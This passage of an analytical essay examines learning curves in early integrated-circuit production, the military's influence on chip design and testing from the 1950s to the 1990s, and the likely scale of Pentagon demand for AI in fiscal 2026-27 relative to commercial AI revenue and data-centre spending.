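In the usual account of the chip case, which Mowery gives, military volume moved firms quickly down their learning curves until chips were cheap enough for commercial customers. The price data fit this explanation but would also fit others. Cheaper goods sell more, so some of the correlation between volume and price must come from lower prices increasing sales. Prices may also fall for reasons unrelated to cumulative production, such as a discovery in another industry.

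Researchers would like to separate experience from the general passage of time, but steady growth makes this nearly impossible. Suppose that output grows at a constant rate *g*, so that cumulative output eventually grows at that rate too, and that price falls at a constant rate *m* for reasons that have nothing to do with volume. Then

*Q* ∝ e^(*gt*) and *P* ∝ e^(−*mt*), so *P* ∝ *Q*^(−*m*/*g*).

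The result is a perfect learning curve with *b* = *m*/*g*, although nobody has learned anything from production.

Nagy, Farmer, Bui and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, showed that this is common. They collected costs and output for 62 technologies and tested how well several formulas, fitted to the earlier years, predicted the later ones. Wright's relation gave the best forecasts, but a generalised form of Moore's law, in which costs fall by a constant percentage each year, did nearly as well because output of most of the technologies had grown roughly exponentially. Either formula can be used for forecasting, but a government deciding whether to buy more needs to know which one describes the cause, because if costs fall with time regardless of output, it could get the same price by waiting.

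The early chip data have the same problem. Cumulative output accounts for about 99% of the variation in the logarithm of price from 1962 to 1968, but so does a steady price decline of about 41% a year. When Irwin and Klenow added a time trend to their own estimates, the average learning rate hardly changed, but the rate for the 1-megabit generation fell from 18% to 1% and the rate for the 4-megabit generation rose from 19% to 32%.

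### Evidence from wartime production

In *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) studied American military production in the Second World War because output in that period didn't grow steadily or depend much on price. The armed forces ordered what they needed, largely regardless of cost, and orders rose very quickly and then levelled off or fell. Ford, for example, began making one model of armoured car in May 1943, reached about 400 a month by September and had cut production sharply by the following spring. The hours of labour per car kept falling even as monthly output shrank, which is what one would expect if cumulative experience matters.

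They assembled 152 monthly series on labour per unit for aircraft, ships and vehicles, unit costs for more than 500 military products, and price indices for army contracts. For each dataset, they estimated how much of the fall in cost was associated with experience and how much with time alone.

| Data | Learning rate after allowing for time | Share of the fall due to time |
|---|---|---|
| Labour per unit | 14% | 33% |
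| Unit costs | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 7% | 54% |

Lafond and colleagues conclude that experience and time contributed about equally. The journal version, published two years later as *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), reaches the same conclusion. This is good evidence that a surge in government orders can lower costs. But the learning rates were well below the 20% that people often assume, and they varied a lot between products. The result for contract prices is also fragile. If the analysis includes a separate time trend for each category of goods, the effect of experience disappears, although the estimate is then too imprecise to rule out a real effect.

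"Experience" here also includes anything else that grows with output, such as new machines or research. For example, American yards built cargo vessels called Liberty ships in great numbers during the Second World War, and the labour needed per ship fell greatly. A well-known 1965 analysis attributed the fall to learning by workers and managers. Peter Thompson went back to the records in 2001 and collected better data on the yards' capital. According to Lafond and colleagues' summary, he found that earlier writers had greatly overestimated the learning and that labour productivity had improved mostly because the yards had more equipment.

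Large orders also led shipyards to buy the equipment, so a government that wants cheaper ships may not care whether the saving comes from practised welders or better cranes. The source of the saving does matter for predicting costs, since an order that brings in no new investment should lower them by less.

It is also uncertain whether factories lose the skills they gain from production. If they do, a customer has to keep ordering to preserve the gains from its earlier orders. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (Thompson 2007) found much less forgetting than earlier studies had, and possibly none. The quality of the Apollo gates was erratic after their production line had been shut for several months, which suggests some skill was lost, but this is a single case and the manufacturer soon corrected the problem.

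If the wartime split applied to chips, with half of the price fall due to time, *b* would be about 0.19 and the true learning rate about 12%. Removing the government's orders would then have made chips about 50% more expensive at the end of 1964 rather than 120%, which is still a substantial effect. But nobody knows whether the wartime split applies to chips. Lafond and colleagues warn that wartime factories mostly made large numbers of fixed designs, whereas chip makers kept changing theirs.

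### Does AI have a learning curve?

An AI developer has no production run to learn from, but an answer of a given quality can still get cheaper. Developers usually charge by the token, a word or part of a word that the model reads or writes. Analysts measure the fall in price by choosing a score on a standard test and finding the cheapest model that reaches it at each date.

Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* tracked the price of matching GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, on a broad test of academic knowledge. The price per million tokens fell more than 280-fold, from $20 in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, whereas chip prices took six years to fall twentyfold.

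How fast prices fall depends heavily on the test and the score. *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025), by Cottier, Snodin, Owen and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI, reports annual price falls ranging from 9-fold to 900-fold, with a median of 50-fold. The fastest falls were the most recent, so they may not last. *The Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach, Lynch, Mertens and colleagues, puts the fall at 5- to 10-fold a year, based on the cost of running whole tests rather than the price per token. The cost of a whole test seems the better measure, because some models use many more tokens than others to reach the same answer.

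These figures all show the falling price of existing abilities. The newest models may cost more per task than the ones they replace, partly because they generate a lot of text while working through a problem.

Gundlach and colleagues also tried to separate the causes. They looked only at models that anyone can download and run, reasoning that changes in profit margins should matter less because many companies compete to host these models. They then divided out the falling price of hardware. This left an improvement of about threefold a year, which they attribute to better algorithms. If the total is 5- to 10-fold, hardware and competition together account for the remaining factor of roughly 1.7 to 3.3.

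Better algorithms also make models cheaper to run. Developers can train small models to imitate large ones, store a model's numbers less precisely, or design it so that only part of it runs for each token. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the training computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

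None of these estimates separates experience from use, which would be hard for the reason Nagy and colleagues gave, since use of AI has grown quickly throughout. But a rough calculation suggests that factory-style experience cannot explain much of the fall in price. At the early chips' learning rate, a 280-fold price fall takes more than 21 doublings, so cumulative use would have had to grow nearly three-million-fold in under two years. ChatGPT had a million users within its first week. Even if everyone on Earth had then used it every week, cumulative use would have grown that much only if each person also used it several times as heavily as those first users. Better algorithms are a simpler explanation, though AI could also have a much steeper learning curve than chips did.

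The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, before its chatbot became popular, and soon charged about a tenth of what OpenAI charged for GPT-4o, a model of broadly similar ability. DeepSeek had served far fewer customers than OpenAI, so its low price seems to have come from its engineers' research, and perhaps a willingness to accept thin margins, rather than from a longer history of sales.

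Use does help in some ways. Engineers who run a model for millions of people learn which requests are slow or expensive, and developers can train later models on users' corrections. A busy data centre can also process many requests together, which lowers the cost of each. That last saving depends on current rather than cumulative traffic, so it would disappear if the customers left. Extra demand can also raise costs for a while, as it did when Anthropic bought short-term compute at higher prices.

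Forward pricing also works differently for AI developers, who run losses mainly to pay for new models. Anthropic lost money in 2025, but PitchBook's estimate of its gross margin suggests that it now charges well above the direct cost of serving its customers. It does not appear to be selling answers at a loss in the hope that practice will lower the cost of later ones.

Hardware is the part of AI most likely to follow Wright's relation, because factories still make AI processors on wafers and have to improve their yields. If those processors behave like the memory chips that Irwin and Klenow studied, a large order would make them cheaper for every customer of the same factory, but most of the gain would disappear within a few years, when the next generation replaced them.

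## How military specifications shaped chip design

The American B-58 bomber, which first flew in 1956, had about twelve times as many active electronic components (tubes and transistors) as the B-17 of the Second World War. Ground radars had grown even more complex. According to Air Force Systems Command, complicated equipment sometimes ran for only minutes between failures, and the cost of spare parts, repairs and training was rising quickly.

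The problem was mostly one of numbers. If a machine has *n* parts that each run for an average time *T* before failing, and it stops when any one of them fails, then

average time between breakdowns = *T* / *n*.

If each part lasts a century on average, a computer with 9,000 parts will break down about every four days. Transistors lasted longer than vacuum tubes, but engineers were adding parts so quickly that equipment still wasn't reliable enough. Each new part also needed several soldered joints, which could fail too.

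### Three services, three answers

The Army Signal Corps backed the Micro-Module, which came out of an earlier Navy project nicknamed Tinkertoy. Tinkertoy machines had stacked small wafers carrying ordinary parts, joined them with upright wires and put a vacuum tube on top. The Micro-Module used transistors instead of tubes. It was small, and the Army hoped automatic assembly would make it cheap, but it still consisted of separate parts with joints between them.

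The Navy supported thin-film circuits, which manufacturers made by depositing films on an inactive base to form the resistors, capacitors and connections. This removed many joints, but they still had to make the transistors separately and attach them afterwards.

The Air Force cared more about reliability than small size. In 1958 it asked for devices that were at least ten times as reliable as existing components, were much smaller and lighter, cost less and performed at least as well. It had already chosen a method, "molecular electronics", in which a single block of material would do the work of a whole circuit. Engineers would treat the block so that it behaved as, say, an amplifier, instead of shrinking the old parts and wiring them together.

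Westinghouse began work under a contract in April 1959, with $2 million of emergency money to spend in ten months. Scientists and the Pentagon's own advisory group on electron tubes objected that the plan rested on abstract requirements rather than established science. Their objection was reasonable, and Westinghouse had a difficult first year, but by February 1960 it could show a record-player amplifier with perhaps a tenth of the usual soldered connections.

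The approach that succeeded was less radical. Kilby's and Noyce's circuits still contained recognisable transistors and resistors, but in one piece of semiconductor. Air Force officers saw Kilby's circuit as another way to reach the same goal and paid Texas Instruments to develop it. Their reliability target proved more useful than their choice of method, and it helped that they were willing to fund an alternative within months of making that choice.

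### The demonstration computer

To persuade equipment designers, the Air Force had Texas Instruments build two computers that did the same job. One contained about 9,000 separate components and the other 587 integrated circuits, according to *The Integrated Circuit and the Future of AI Leadership* (Kreps 2026). The company and the Air Force showed both computers to technical audiences in Dayton, Washington and Los Angeles in October 1961.

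Even if a chip were no more reliable than one of the parts it replaced, cutting the number of parts from 9,000 to 587 would make the time between breakdowns about fifteen times longer. That would more than meet the Air Force's target, but nobody in 1961 had enough operating experience to know how long chips lasted. The demonstration showed that engineers could build a working computer from chips.

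Air Force Systems Command credits the October demonstrations with bringing hesitant companies into the field, and mentions Fairchild's first circuits in the same passage. But Fairchild had announced its first chip in March, so the demonstrations could not have prompted it. They may have mattered more to companies that built military equipment, which had to decide whether to use chips in their next products.

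These companies also needed circuits that suited their equipment, and designing a new chip for a small production run was expensive. Some manufacturers therefore offered a "universal" chip with unconnected components. One from Sprague measured 0.07 by 0.2 inches and held 31 components, including seven transistors. The customer chose how to connect them, and the manufacturer only had to change the final metal pattern. The Air Force encouraged chip and equipment designers to work together because equipment designers tended to ask for circuits that nobody could make yet, and chip designers did not know what the equipment needed.

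### One gate or many circuits

Apollo and Minuteman II both required very reliable electronics, but Hall chose a single standard gate while Autonetics paid for custom circuits. Hall's gate had three inputs, and its output was on only when all three were off. Designers can build any logic circuit from enough of these gates, though they may need more chips than with a mixture of gate types.

Hall's choice made reliability much easier to prove. Suppose an engineer wants to be 95% sure that a type of chip fails no more than once in 10 million hours of operation. If chips fail at a steady rate *r*, the chance of seeing no failures in *H* hours of testing is e^(−*rH*). Setting this to 5% gives

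*H* ≈ 3 / *r*,

or 30 million chip-hours without a failure. A laboratory could get there by running 10,000 chips for about four months. With 22 different circuits, the number that Texas Instruments designed for Minuteman II, it might have to repeat the whole exercise 22 times. (In practice, circuits from the same production line share many of their faults, so evidence about one says something about the others.)

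By the middle of 1964, Apollo computers had run for 19 million chip-hours with two failures, one of which was caused by moving the computer. Air Force Systems Command put the expected life of these chips at 20 million hours, or more than 2,000 years. Even at that rate, a computer with 4,100 such chips would lose one about every seven months and have about a 4% chance of losing one during a 200-hour Moon mission.

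### Testing becomes a standard

Military customers also changed how manufacturers tested chips. Many weak chips fail early, so a manufacturer can use burn-in, which means running every chip at high temperature for several days and discarding those that stop working. Engineers can then cut open the failed chips, find the cause and correct the production process. In Fairchild's life tests, five chips failed in about the first 6.7 million hours, but only three failed in the next 26 million, which the company ran on newer chips. The failure rate fell to less than a sixth of its earlier level, though eight failures are too few to estimate the drop precisely.

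Such testing cost money, and at first each programme had its own rules. In 1968 the Pentagon collected test methods for chips into one standard, MIL-STD-883, which described how to heat and cool chips repeatedly, spin them in a centrifuge, check their packages for leaks and burn them in. Manufacturers remained free to design the circuits themselves, so they could sell the same design with or without the military tests. Civilian customers who needed tougher parts could order the tested version.

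"Military grade" chips were easy to treat as a separate product. The military usually wanted chips that worked from −55°C to 125°C, while most office equipment needed only 0°C to 70°C. As civilian sales grew, fewer manufacturers had a reason to design for the wider range first.

### The microprocessor came from calculators

The microprocessor, which puts a computer's central processing unit on one chip, was the first major advance in chips since the transistor that did not depend on military customers. In *The Microcomputer*, a study for the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, Kleiman (1975) interviewed managers from all the major manufacturers. He concluded that the armed forces had not paid for the research, bought the first chips, or been one of the inventors' target markets.

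Demand from calculator makers helped bring about the microprocessor, much as demand from missile programmes had helped the first chips. In the late 1960s, manufacturers were struggling with a technology called MOS, which could fit many transistors on a cheap chip but was slower than the established kind. Calculators needed a lot of cheap circuitry but not much speed, so their makers gave MOS suppliers steady orders while the suppliers improved the technology. A Japanese calculator company asked Intel for a set of specialised chips, and Intel's engineers proposed a programmable processor instead, which became the 4004 of 1971. Like Hall's gate, it was a general-purpose part that Intel could sell to many other customers.

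Kleiman found that the leading manufacturers preferred large civilian markets, partly to avoid the military's demands for reliability and operation across a wide temperature range. Smaller companies took the military work, selling high-priced parts in short production runs. He expected the armed forces to benefit anyway, because the same industry supplied both markets and kept improving its products, and they did, but slowly.

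### Why military chips fell behind

By the late 1970s the military bought only about 7% of chips, according to the Department of Defense's *Very High Speed Integrated Circuits (VHSIC) Technology Availability Program Plan* (1986). Military equipment adopted each generation of chips eight to ten years after commercial products did. The plan attributed this delay to the military's small market share, the high cost of designing chips for small orders, the rapid disappearance of older parts, and programme managers' reluctance to risk their schedules on a new chip.

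Slow weapon programmes made this much worse. In the late 1960s a weapon took seven or eight years to go from early research to production, but by the late 1970s it took almost fifteen. A generation of chips lasted about four years, so even the newest chip available at the start would be three generations old by the time production began. Replacing the chip meant redesigning and retesting the equipment, so engineers usually kept the old one.

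Military testing rules added to the delay. The Advisory Group on Electron Devices, by then chaired by Kilby, reported in *DoD Silicon Investment Strategy* (1992) that most chips in military equipment were commercial parts, some with superficial changes to their production, packaging or testing. These changes and the accompanying paperwork raised prices substantially. The group doubted that the approved parts were any better, and found that they were often more than a generation behind in performance and quality.

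By then, commercial factories also had longer production runs, which gave them a better chance to find and correct faults. Special testing can remove weak chips from a small batch, but it doesn't replace the experience a factory gains from making a large one.

### The VHSIC programme

In March 1980 the Pentagon started the Very High Speed Integrated Circuits (VHSIC) programme to try to close the gap. It lasted ten years and cost about $918 million, according to the VHSIC Program Office's *Very High Speed Integrated Circuits* (1990). Because the programme mainly funded research and development, it tested whether the Pentagon could influence chip design with research money after losing its power as a customer.

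The contracts required Honeywell, Hughes, IBM, Texas Instruments, TRW and Westinghouse to make chips with features as small as 1.25 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) that ran at 25 megahertz. Honeywell, IBM and TRW then worked on chips with 0.5-micron features that would run at 100 megahertz. The programme also paid for better manufacturing equipment and for trials of the new chips in existing weapons.

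In *Optimal Planning and Execution of DOD VLSI Activities* (1982), the Defense Science Board thought the technical goals were realistic and expected the programme to bring advanced chips into major weapons at least three years sooner. It worried most that the armed forces would be slow to use the chips, and proposed spending up to about $50 million more a year on putting them into weapons.

GAO (1985) found that contractors had made technical advances but suffered significant delays with the first generation of chips. GAO wanted the Pentagon to finish and independently test those chips, and advised it not to approve another $62.2 million in subsidies for using them. The Pentagon disagreed, and GAO closed the recommendation, which had no effect.

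By 1986 the Pentagon counted over 40 weapon programmes that were working on using VHSIC technology. The first VHSIC chips in an operational system had gone into a radar jammer in 1985. According to the Pentagon, contractors had invested more than $1 billion of their own money in advanced chip facilities, but it is unclear how much of that they would have spent anyway.

Outside judgements of VHSIC vary. The Advisory Group on Electron Devices believed that the programme had sped up the military's use of new chips and had an important effect on commercial progress, but complained that it had absorbed almost all of the Pentagon's research money for silicon chips, leaving very little research under way when it ended. In *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025*, Blessing (2025) finds no major technical advances and sees the main success as encouraging American chip makers to invest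 in long-term research and to specialise.

VHSIC may have helped the Pentagon catch up, but it did not give the United States a lasting lead. Congress wanted strict export controls on VHSIC chips, like those on weapons, although general-purpose chips normally came under looser commercial rules. By the end of the programme, the VHSIC Program Office saw no need for special treatment, partly because companies in Europe and the western Pacific had comparable technology.

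The most durable product of the Pentagon's Very High Speed Integrated Circuits program was probably VHDL, a language engineers use to describe what a chip does without tying the description to one manufacturing process. The Pentagon needed it because suppliers kept discontinuing old parts. With a VHDL description, a manufacturer could make a replacement using current methods. Commercial designers wanted such a language because their chips were becoming too complicated to design by hand, and VHDL became an international engineering standard.

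### Back to commercial parts

In 1992 the Advisory Group on Electron Devices advised the Pentagon to buy commercial chips unless it had a clear and compelling reason not to. Exceptions included some chips that had to withstand nuclear radiation. The advisers had an example of what commercial electronics could do from the 1991 Gulf War, when troops used more commercial satellite-navigation receivers than military ones.

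In June 1994 Secretary of Defense William Perry, who had chaired the favourable 1982 review of VHSIC, ordered the armed services to use performance specifications and commercial standards where they could. Programme managers had previously had to justify departing from the military standard. Now officials who wanted to impose a detailed military specification on a new weapon generally needed a waiver. MIL-STD-883 remained in use.

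The Pentagon now accounts for less than 1% of world chip demand, by recent estimates. In 1992 it bought about $3 billion of chips, when American companies produced more than $30 billion, though this compares its purchases with national output rather than world demand. It still buys many old designs because aircraft and missiles stay in service for decades. Kreps notes that manufacturers no longer make some of these chips in large numbers, so the military has to look for them on secondary markets, where it may get counterfeits.

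The Pentagon's small demand for chips also leaves it exposed to its suppliers' decisions. It had relied on IBM for secure chip production since 2004, but IBM sold its factories to GlobalFoundries in 2015. In 2018 GlobalFoundries stopped developing chips smaller than the 12-nanometre generation, which Blessing says surprised the Pentagon. The Pentagon gave the company another ten-year contract in 2023, with a headline value of $3.1 billion, but only for chips of 12 nanometres and larger. For newer chips, it awarded Intel $3 billion in 2024, but Intel's plans also depend mainly on commercial customers.

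### Does a looser specification produce more innovation?

The history of chip design suggests that buyers get better results by describing a problem than by prescribing a solution, but one case cannot prove it. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje, Van Reenen and colleagues, 2021) tested the idea using the Air Force programme that let small firms propose their own technologies.

The Air Force added these open topics to its small-business research contracts in 2018, alongside conventional topics for which it specified the technology. Reviewers scored the proposals, so the researchers could compare firms that scored just above the cutoff for an award with firms that scored just below it. These firms should be similar on average, so later differences between them should mostly reflect the award.

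Winning a first open award raised a firm's chance of getting venture capital by about 5 percentage points, an increase equal to roughly two-thirds of the average rate. It also raised the chance of a later military contract outside the small-business programme by 7 or 8 points, about half the average rate. The second result matters because venture funding alone doesn't show that a company's product is useful to the Air Force. Conventional awards were typically larger but had no measurable effect on either outcome. They mainly made a firm more likely to win another award from the same programme.

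The researchers attribute part of the difference to who applied. Open topics attracted younger firms and more newcomers, while conventional topics drew many repeat winners that had become good at meeting the Air Force's requests. Open topics also differed in other ways, including award size, so comparing the two could mislead. The researchers therefore also looked within the conventional programme and found that awards did more for innovation when the topic was less specific, which supports the view that freedom to choose the technology matters in itself.

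The study covered small research awards rather than orders for thousands of chips, and it followed firms for only a few years. It also doesn't show that the Air Force should stop writing specifications. A start-up's original idea is not much help when a missile needs a replacement part that fits an existing socket.

### When a requirement reaches everyone's product

A manufacturer facing a military requirement can change its product for all customers or make a separate version. Suppose that meeting the requirement adds *k* to the cost of each chip, that civilian customers would pay *v* extra for the improvement, and that a separate military version would cost a fixed amount *S* to set up. If the manufacturer sells *N* chips to civilians, one product for everybody is cheaper when

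(*k* − *v*) × *N* < *S*.

In a hypothetical case, *k* is $1, *v* is 20 cents and *S* is $4 million. According to Tilton's figures, private customers bought about 300,000 chips in 1964. Adding the military feature to all those chips would have cost a net $240,000 or so, which is less than *S*, so the manufacturer would have made one product. In 1968 private customers bought about 85 million chips. Adding the feature would then have cost a net $68 million, which is more than *S*, so the manufacturer would have made two products.

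If civilians value the improvement at more than it costs, *k* − *v* is negative and the requirement spreads however large the civilian market becomes. Fewer failures and smaller circuits met this condition because every computer maker wanted them, and VHDL met it too. Operation at −55°C and resistance to nuclear radiation were not worth their cost to civilians. A requirement is also more likely to spread if it comes before the industry has settled on a design, when *N* is small and engineers have little to redo. Secrecy and export controls make a requirement less likely to spread, because a company cannot freely sell the improved product to its other customers.

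The manufacturer can also refuse if both options would cost more than the military's business is worth. The armed forces must then buy what everyone else buys or pay for the difference themselves. Leading chip makers had largely reached this point by the 1970s. An AI developer can often adapt a finished model for one customer with some further training, so *S* is fairly low. An unusual military requirement therefore seems more likely to produce a separate model than to change the one everybody uses.

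## How large military demand for AI is beside the commercial market

In 1962 the US government bought nearly all the integrated circuits that American industry sold. Nobody publishes a comparable figure for frontier AI, and one is hard to derive from Pentagon budgets, which group drones, data centres and language models together as AI or autonomy. Many of the largest sums are requests that Congress has not granted, and others are contract ceilings that the Pentagon may never reach.

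Most of the new AI money for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, was to come through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget bills by a simple majority. Congress would have provided it once, outside the annual defence bill, so it appears in the table as one-time money.

| Item | Amount | Status in late November 2026 | What it buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, mid-2025 | Up to $200 million each | Contract ceilings; Anthropic's agreement apparently cancelled | Prototypes that use frontier models |
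| Autonomy and AI, fiscal 2026 | $13.4 billion | Request, spread over 348 budget lines | Mostly vehicles |
| Low-cost weapons, from the 2025 reconciliation law | About $15 billion | Voted | Mass-produced weapons such as drones |
| Drone Dominance, fiscal 2027 | $53.6 billion | Request for one-time money | Drones, defences against drones, logistics |
| AI Arsenal, fiscal 2027 | $29.5 billion | Request for one-time money | Government-owned data centres and supercomputers |
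| Sovereign AI Infrastructure, equipment line, fiscal 2027 | $4.2 billion | Request for one-time money | More computing equipment |
| Sovereign AI Infrastructure, operations line, fiscal 2027 | $12.3 billion | Request for one-time money | Operation and maintenance |
| AI-Enabled Deterrence, fiscal 2027 | $2.4 billion | Request for one-time money | Classified |
| Applying AI to military systems and office work, fiscal 2027 | $6.8 billion | Request, apparently for regular money | In-house and commercial AI, and the work of fitting it in |

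Adding up the rows could count some spending twice. For example, the 2025 law may have paid for some of the drones in the fiscal 2026 request.

### Most autonomy money buys vehicles

The Pentagon gave autonomy its own total for the first time in its fiscal 2026 budget request, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems*. Vehicles accounted for 90% of the $13.4 billion: $9.4 billion for aircraft, $1.7 billion for surface vessels, $734 million for underwater craft and $210 million for ground vehicles. Another $1.2 billion was for software and other technology to connect them. CDO Magazine (2025) lists a further $200 million for AI and automation, which brings the sum to about $13.4 billion.

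Some of those vehicles may contain very little AI. *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request* (Sherman, 2025) describes an analysis that searched budget documents for "autonomy", "autonomous" and "remotely operated". The last term can include aircraft flown by a human pilot from another location.

The fiscal 2027 drone plan is four times as large as the fiscal 2026 plan but divides the money similarly. According to the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), $16.9 billion of the $53.6 billion would buy unmanned vehicles and $14.4 billion would protect more than 250 sites from drones. Another $13.5 billion would go to a logistics network with leased sites and thousands of container platforms, and $4.3 billion to training and supporting drone operators. The remaining $4.5 billion is for software and testing that would let drones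 work together. Software's share is about 8%, compared with 9% the year before.

Even that 8% is a doubtful measure of demand for frontier models. The Pentagon says it would pay for interfaces, mission control and a way to give a group of drones a goal instead of step-by-step orders. A general-purpose model could help with the last of these, but much of the software has to run on the vehicles, which have little room for a large model. The whole plan is also funded from a research account, which makes it look more experimental than it is. In DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons*, Jules Hurst, the acting comptroller, says all the money would go into existing systems and technologies.

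(Three different totals come to about $54 billion, which has caused some confusion. The drone plan is $53.6 billion. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the small office that would manage it, was to get $54.6 billion, up from $225.9 million. And the Pentagon gives $54.0 billion as its total for autonomous and remotely operated systems, which leaves out the $14.4 billion for stopping enemy drones but includes other programmes.)

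### The AI Arsenal and Sovereign AI Infrastructure

The public first learned of the AI Arsenal and Sovereign AI Infrastructure from separate news stories. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* covered the $29.5 billion for the AI Arsenal, and Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request* covered the $4.2 billion for Sovereign AI Infrastructure. Both seemed to be for government-owned AI computers, so readers could reasonably wonder whether the $4.2 billion was part of the $29.5 billion.

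The Department of War's list of one-time requests shows the $29.5 billion and the $4.2 billion as separate lines of a single $46.0 billion programme called Sovereign AI Infrastructure. The Office of the Secretary would hold the $29.5 billion. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the military's computer network, would hold the $4.2 billion and a third line of $12.3 billion for operations. The first two lines can therefore be added, giving $33.7 billion, but adding either of them to the $46.0 billion counts the same money twice. Confusingly, the Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) uses "AI Arsenal" for the whole $46.0 billion.

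Until now the Pentagon has bought graphics processing units (GPUs), the processors that do most AI work, in scattered clusters as each office needed them. It wants instead to build hardened data centres at several sites, cleared for secret intelligence work and equipped with new GPUs and supercomputers. Smaller centres would be placed beside the regional military commands, and units in the field would get computers in containers. Contractors would still own some of the capacity.

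Most of this money would go first to builders and chip makers. Model developers would gain only indirectly, if the Pentagon ran their models on the new machines. It probably would, since it already offers staff the latest commercial models through a service called GenAI.mil. But the plan also includes a central site for training, so the Pentagon may want to train some models of its own.

The sum closest to actual purchases of frontier models is much smaller. The Pentagon counts $58.5 billion for AI and related command systems in its fiscal 2027 request, or $12.5 billion without infrastructure. The smaller total includes $2.2 billion for research and $2.3 billion for two command systems, one of which is the Maven Smart System, software that helps commanders find and choose targets. The largest part, $6.8 billion, is for applying AI. Model developers would receive only some of that, because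 it also covers AI that the Pentagon builds itself and the engineering needed to install AI in a ship or an accounting office.

### What Congress has voted

Congress funded drones through the 2025 reconciliation law, but by late November 2026 it had approved no money for the new AI infrastructure. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Spend $151 Billion on Ships, Missiles, Fighter Jets* (2026) reports that the Pentagon plans to spend about $15 billion of that law's funds on mass-producing low-cost weapons.

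For fiscal 2027 the administration wanted to use the same method on a larger scale. It requested $1.1 trillion in regular funding and assumed that Congress would pass another reconciliation bill with $350 billion for defence. The Congressional Research Service notes that AI and drones were among the priorities in the reconciliation portion.

Senior members of both parties have since given up on the full $350 billion. In June Mitch McConnell, the Republican who chairs the Senate's defence appropriations subcommittee, called another such bill "really not an option", according to MeriTalk. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said the $350 billion was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026), though he left open the possibility of a smaller bill to cover operations in Venezuela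 and Iran. On 23 November Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on McConnell's subcommittee, said Congress was out of time for reconciliation, as Beinart reported in *Coons* (2026). He expected the final defence total to be nearer $1 trillion.

Part of the request survived in another bill. On 16 November the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released a draft that provides, as regular funding, nearly $69 billion that the administration had requested as one-time funding. The committee's summary, *Defense, 2027*, itemises most of this money. Long-term missile contracts appear to receive $40.6 billion, the Golden Dome missile defence system receives $9.4 billion and the F-35 fighter receives $5.7 billion. The draft also includes an extra $3 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group and $2 billion for a task force that defends against drones.

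These items total $60.7 billion, which leaves about $8 billion for everything else the committee moved. Even if AI data centres got all of that, which seems very unlikely, the draft would pay for less than a fifth of the $46.0 billion request. The drone office would get about a twentieth of what the Pentagon wanted for it.

The Senate text is a committee draft, not law. House appropriators released their own bill, worth about $1 trillion, in June (Insinna, *House appropriators release $1 trillion defense bill for FY27*, 2026). In late November, the two chambers still had to agree on a final version.

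The Senate committee objects in principle to one-time money. Its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* argues that companies invest in new capacity when they see steady annual budgets, and that the stopgap laws Congress often passes when it misses its deadline don't extend programmes funded through reconciliation. Almost a year after Congress approved the 2025 money, the Pentagon had obligated only half of it. The committee has an interest in this argument, because it is responsible for regular appropriations and reconciliation bypasses them. But the steady budgets it says suppliers need are what an anchor buyer is usually expected to provide, and the AI Arsenal request doesn't provide them.

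The Pentagon could still pay for some AI by cutting other things. Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, suggested in June that without the extra money it might buy fewer traditional weapons and more cheap autonomous ones. That would help drone makers more than model developers. Lackey (2026) explains in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* that most commanders buy AI software from operations and maintenance accounts, which also pay for training and flying hours, and that the war with Iran has drained these accounts. The White House asked Congress for $87.6 billion in emergency funds in June, but the request included no dedicated money for AI software. The nearest item was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy". Lackey discloses working for a company that sells military planning software, but the lack of dedicated money is easy to check.

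### Shares of revenue and investment

Military demand could matter to AI companies as a share of their sales or as a share of the industry's spending on computing. The two shares need separate comparisons because a model subscription and a new data centre are very different purchases.

OpenAI's two-year contract with the Pentagon has a ceiling of $200 million, which would average $100 million a year if the Pentagon spent it all. That would be 0.2% of OpenAI's annualised revenue, which Fortune reported in December 2026 was about $50 billion. Actual payments may be far lower, since the Pentagon had obligated only a small part of the ceiling. The 2% figure given when the Pentagon announced the deal compared the whole ceiling with a single year's revenue, which was then a fifth of the December 2026 figure.

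Anthropic's revenue of about $17 billion in the third quarter is equivalent to $68 billion a year, which brings the two companies' combined revenue to about $118 billion a year. If Congress granted the whole $6.8 billion request for applying AI, and the Pentagon spent all of it on these two companies, the money would equal about 6% of that revenue.

Commercial spending on computing is larger still. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, roughly $740 billion in total.

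| Military sum | Commercial sum | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| One contract ceiling: $0.1 billion a year | OpenAI's revenue: $50 billion a year | 0.2% |
| Request for applying AI: $6.8 billion | OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue: about $118 billion a year | 6% |
| AI Arsenal request: $29.5 billion | Capital spending of four companies in 2026: about $740 billion | 4% |
| Whole Sovereign AI Infrastructure request: $46.0 billion | The same | 6% |

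The last two ratios are rough and could be too high or too low. The four companies also build warehouses and offices, so not all of the $740 billion is for AI. If only half were, the $46.0 billion would be about 12% of that half. But the Pentagon describes its request as a multi-year investment. Spread over three years, the request would be about 2% of the four companies' annual spending, or about 4% of their AI spending if that is half the total. Including other large builders of data centres, such as Oracle, would lower the ratio further.

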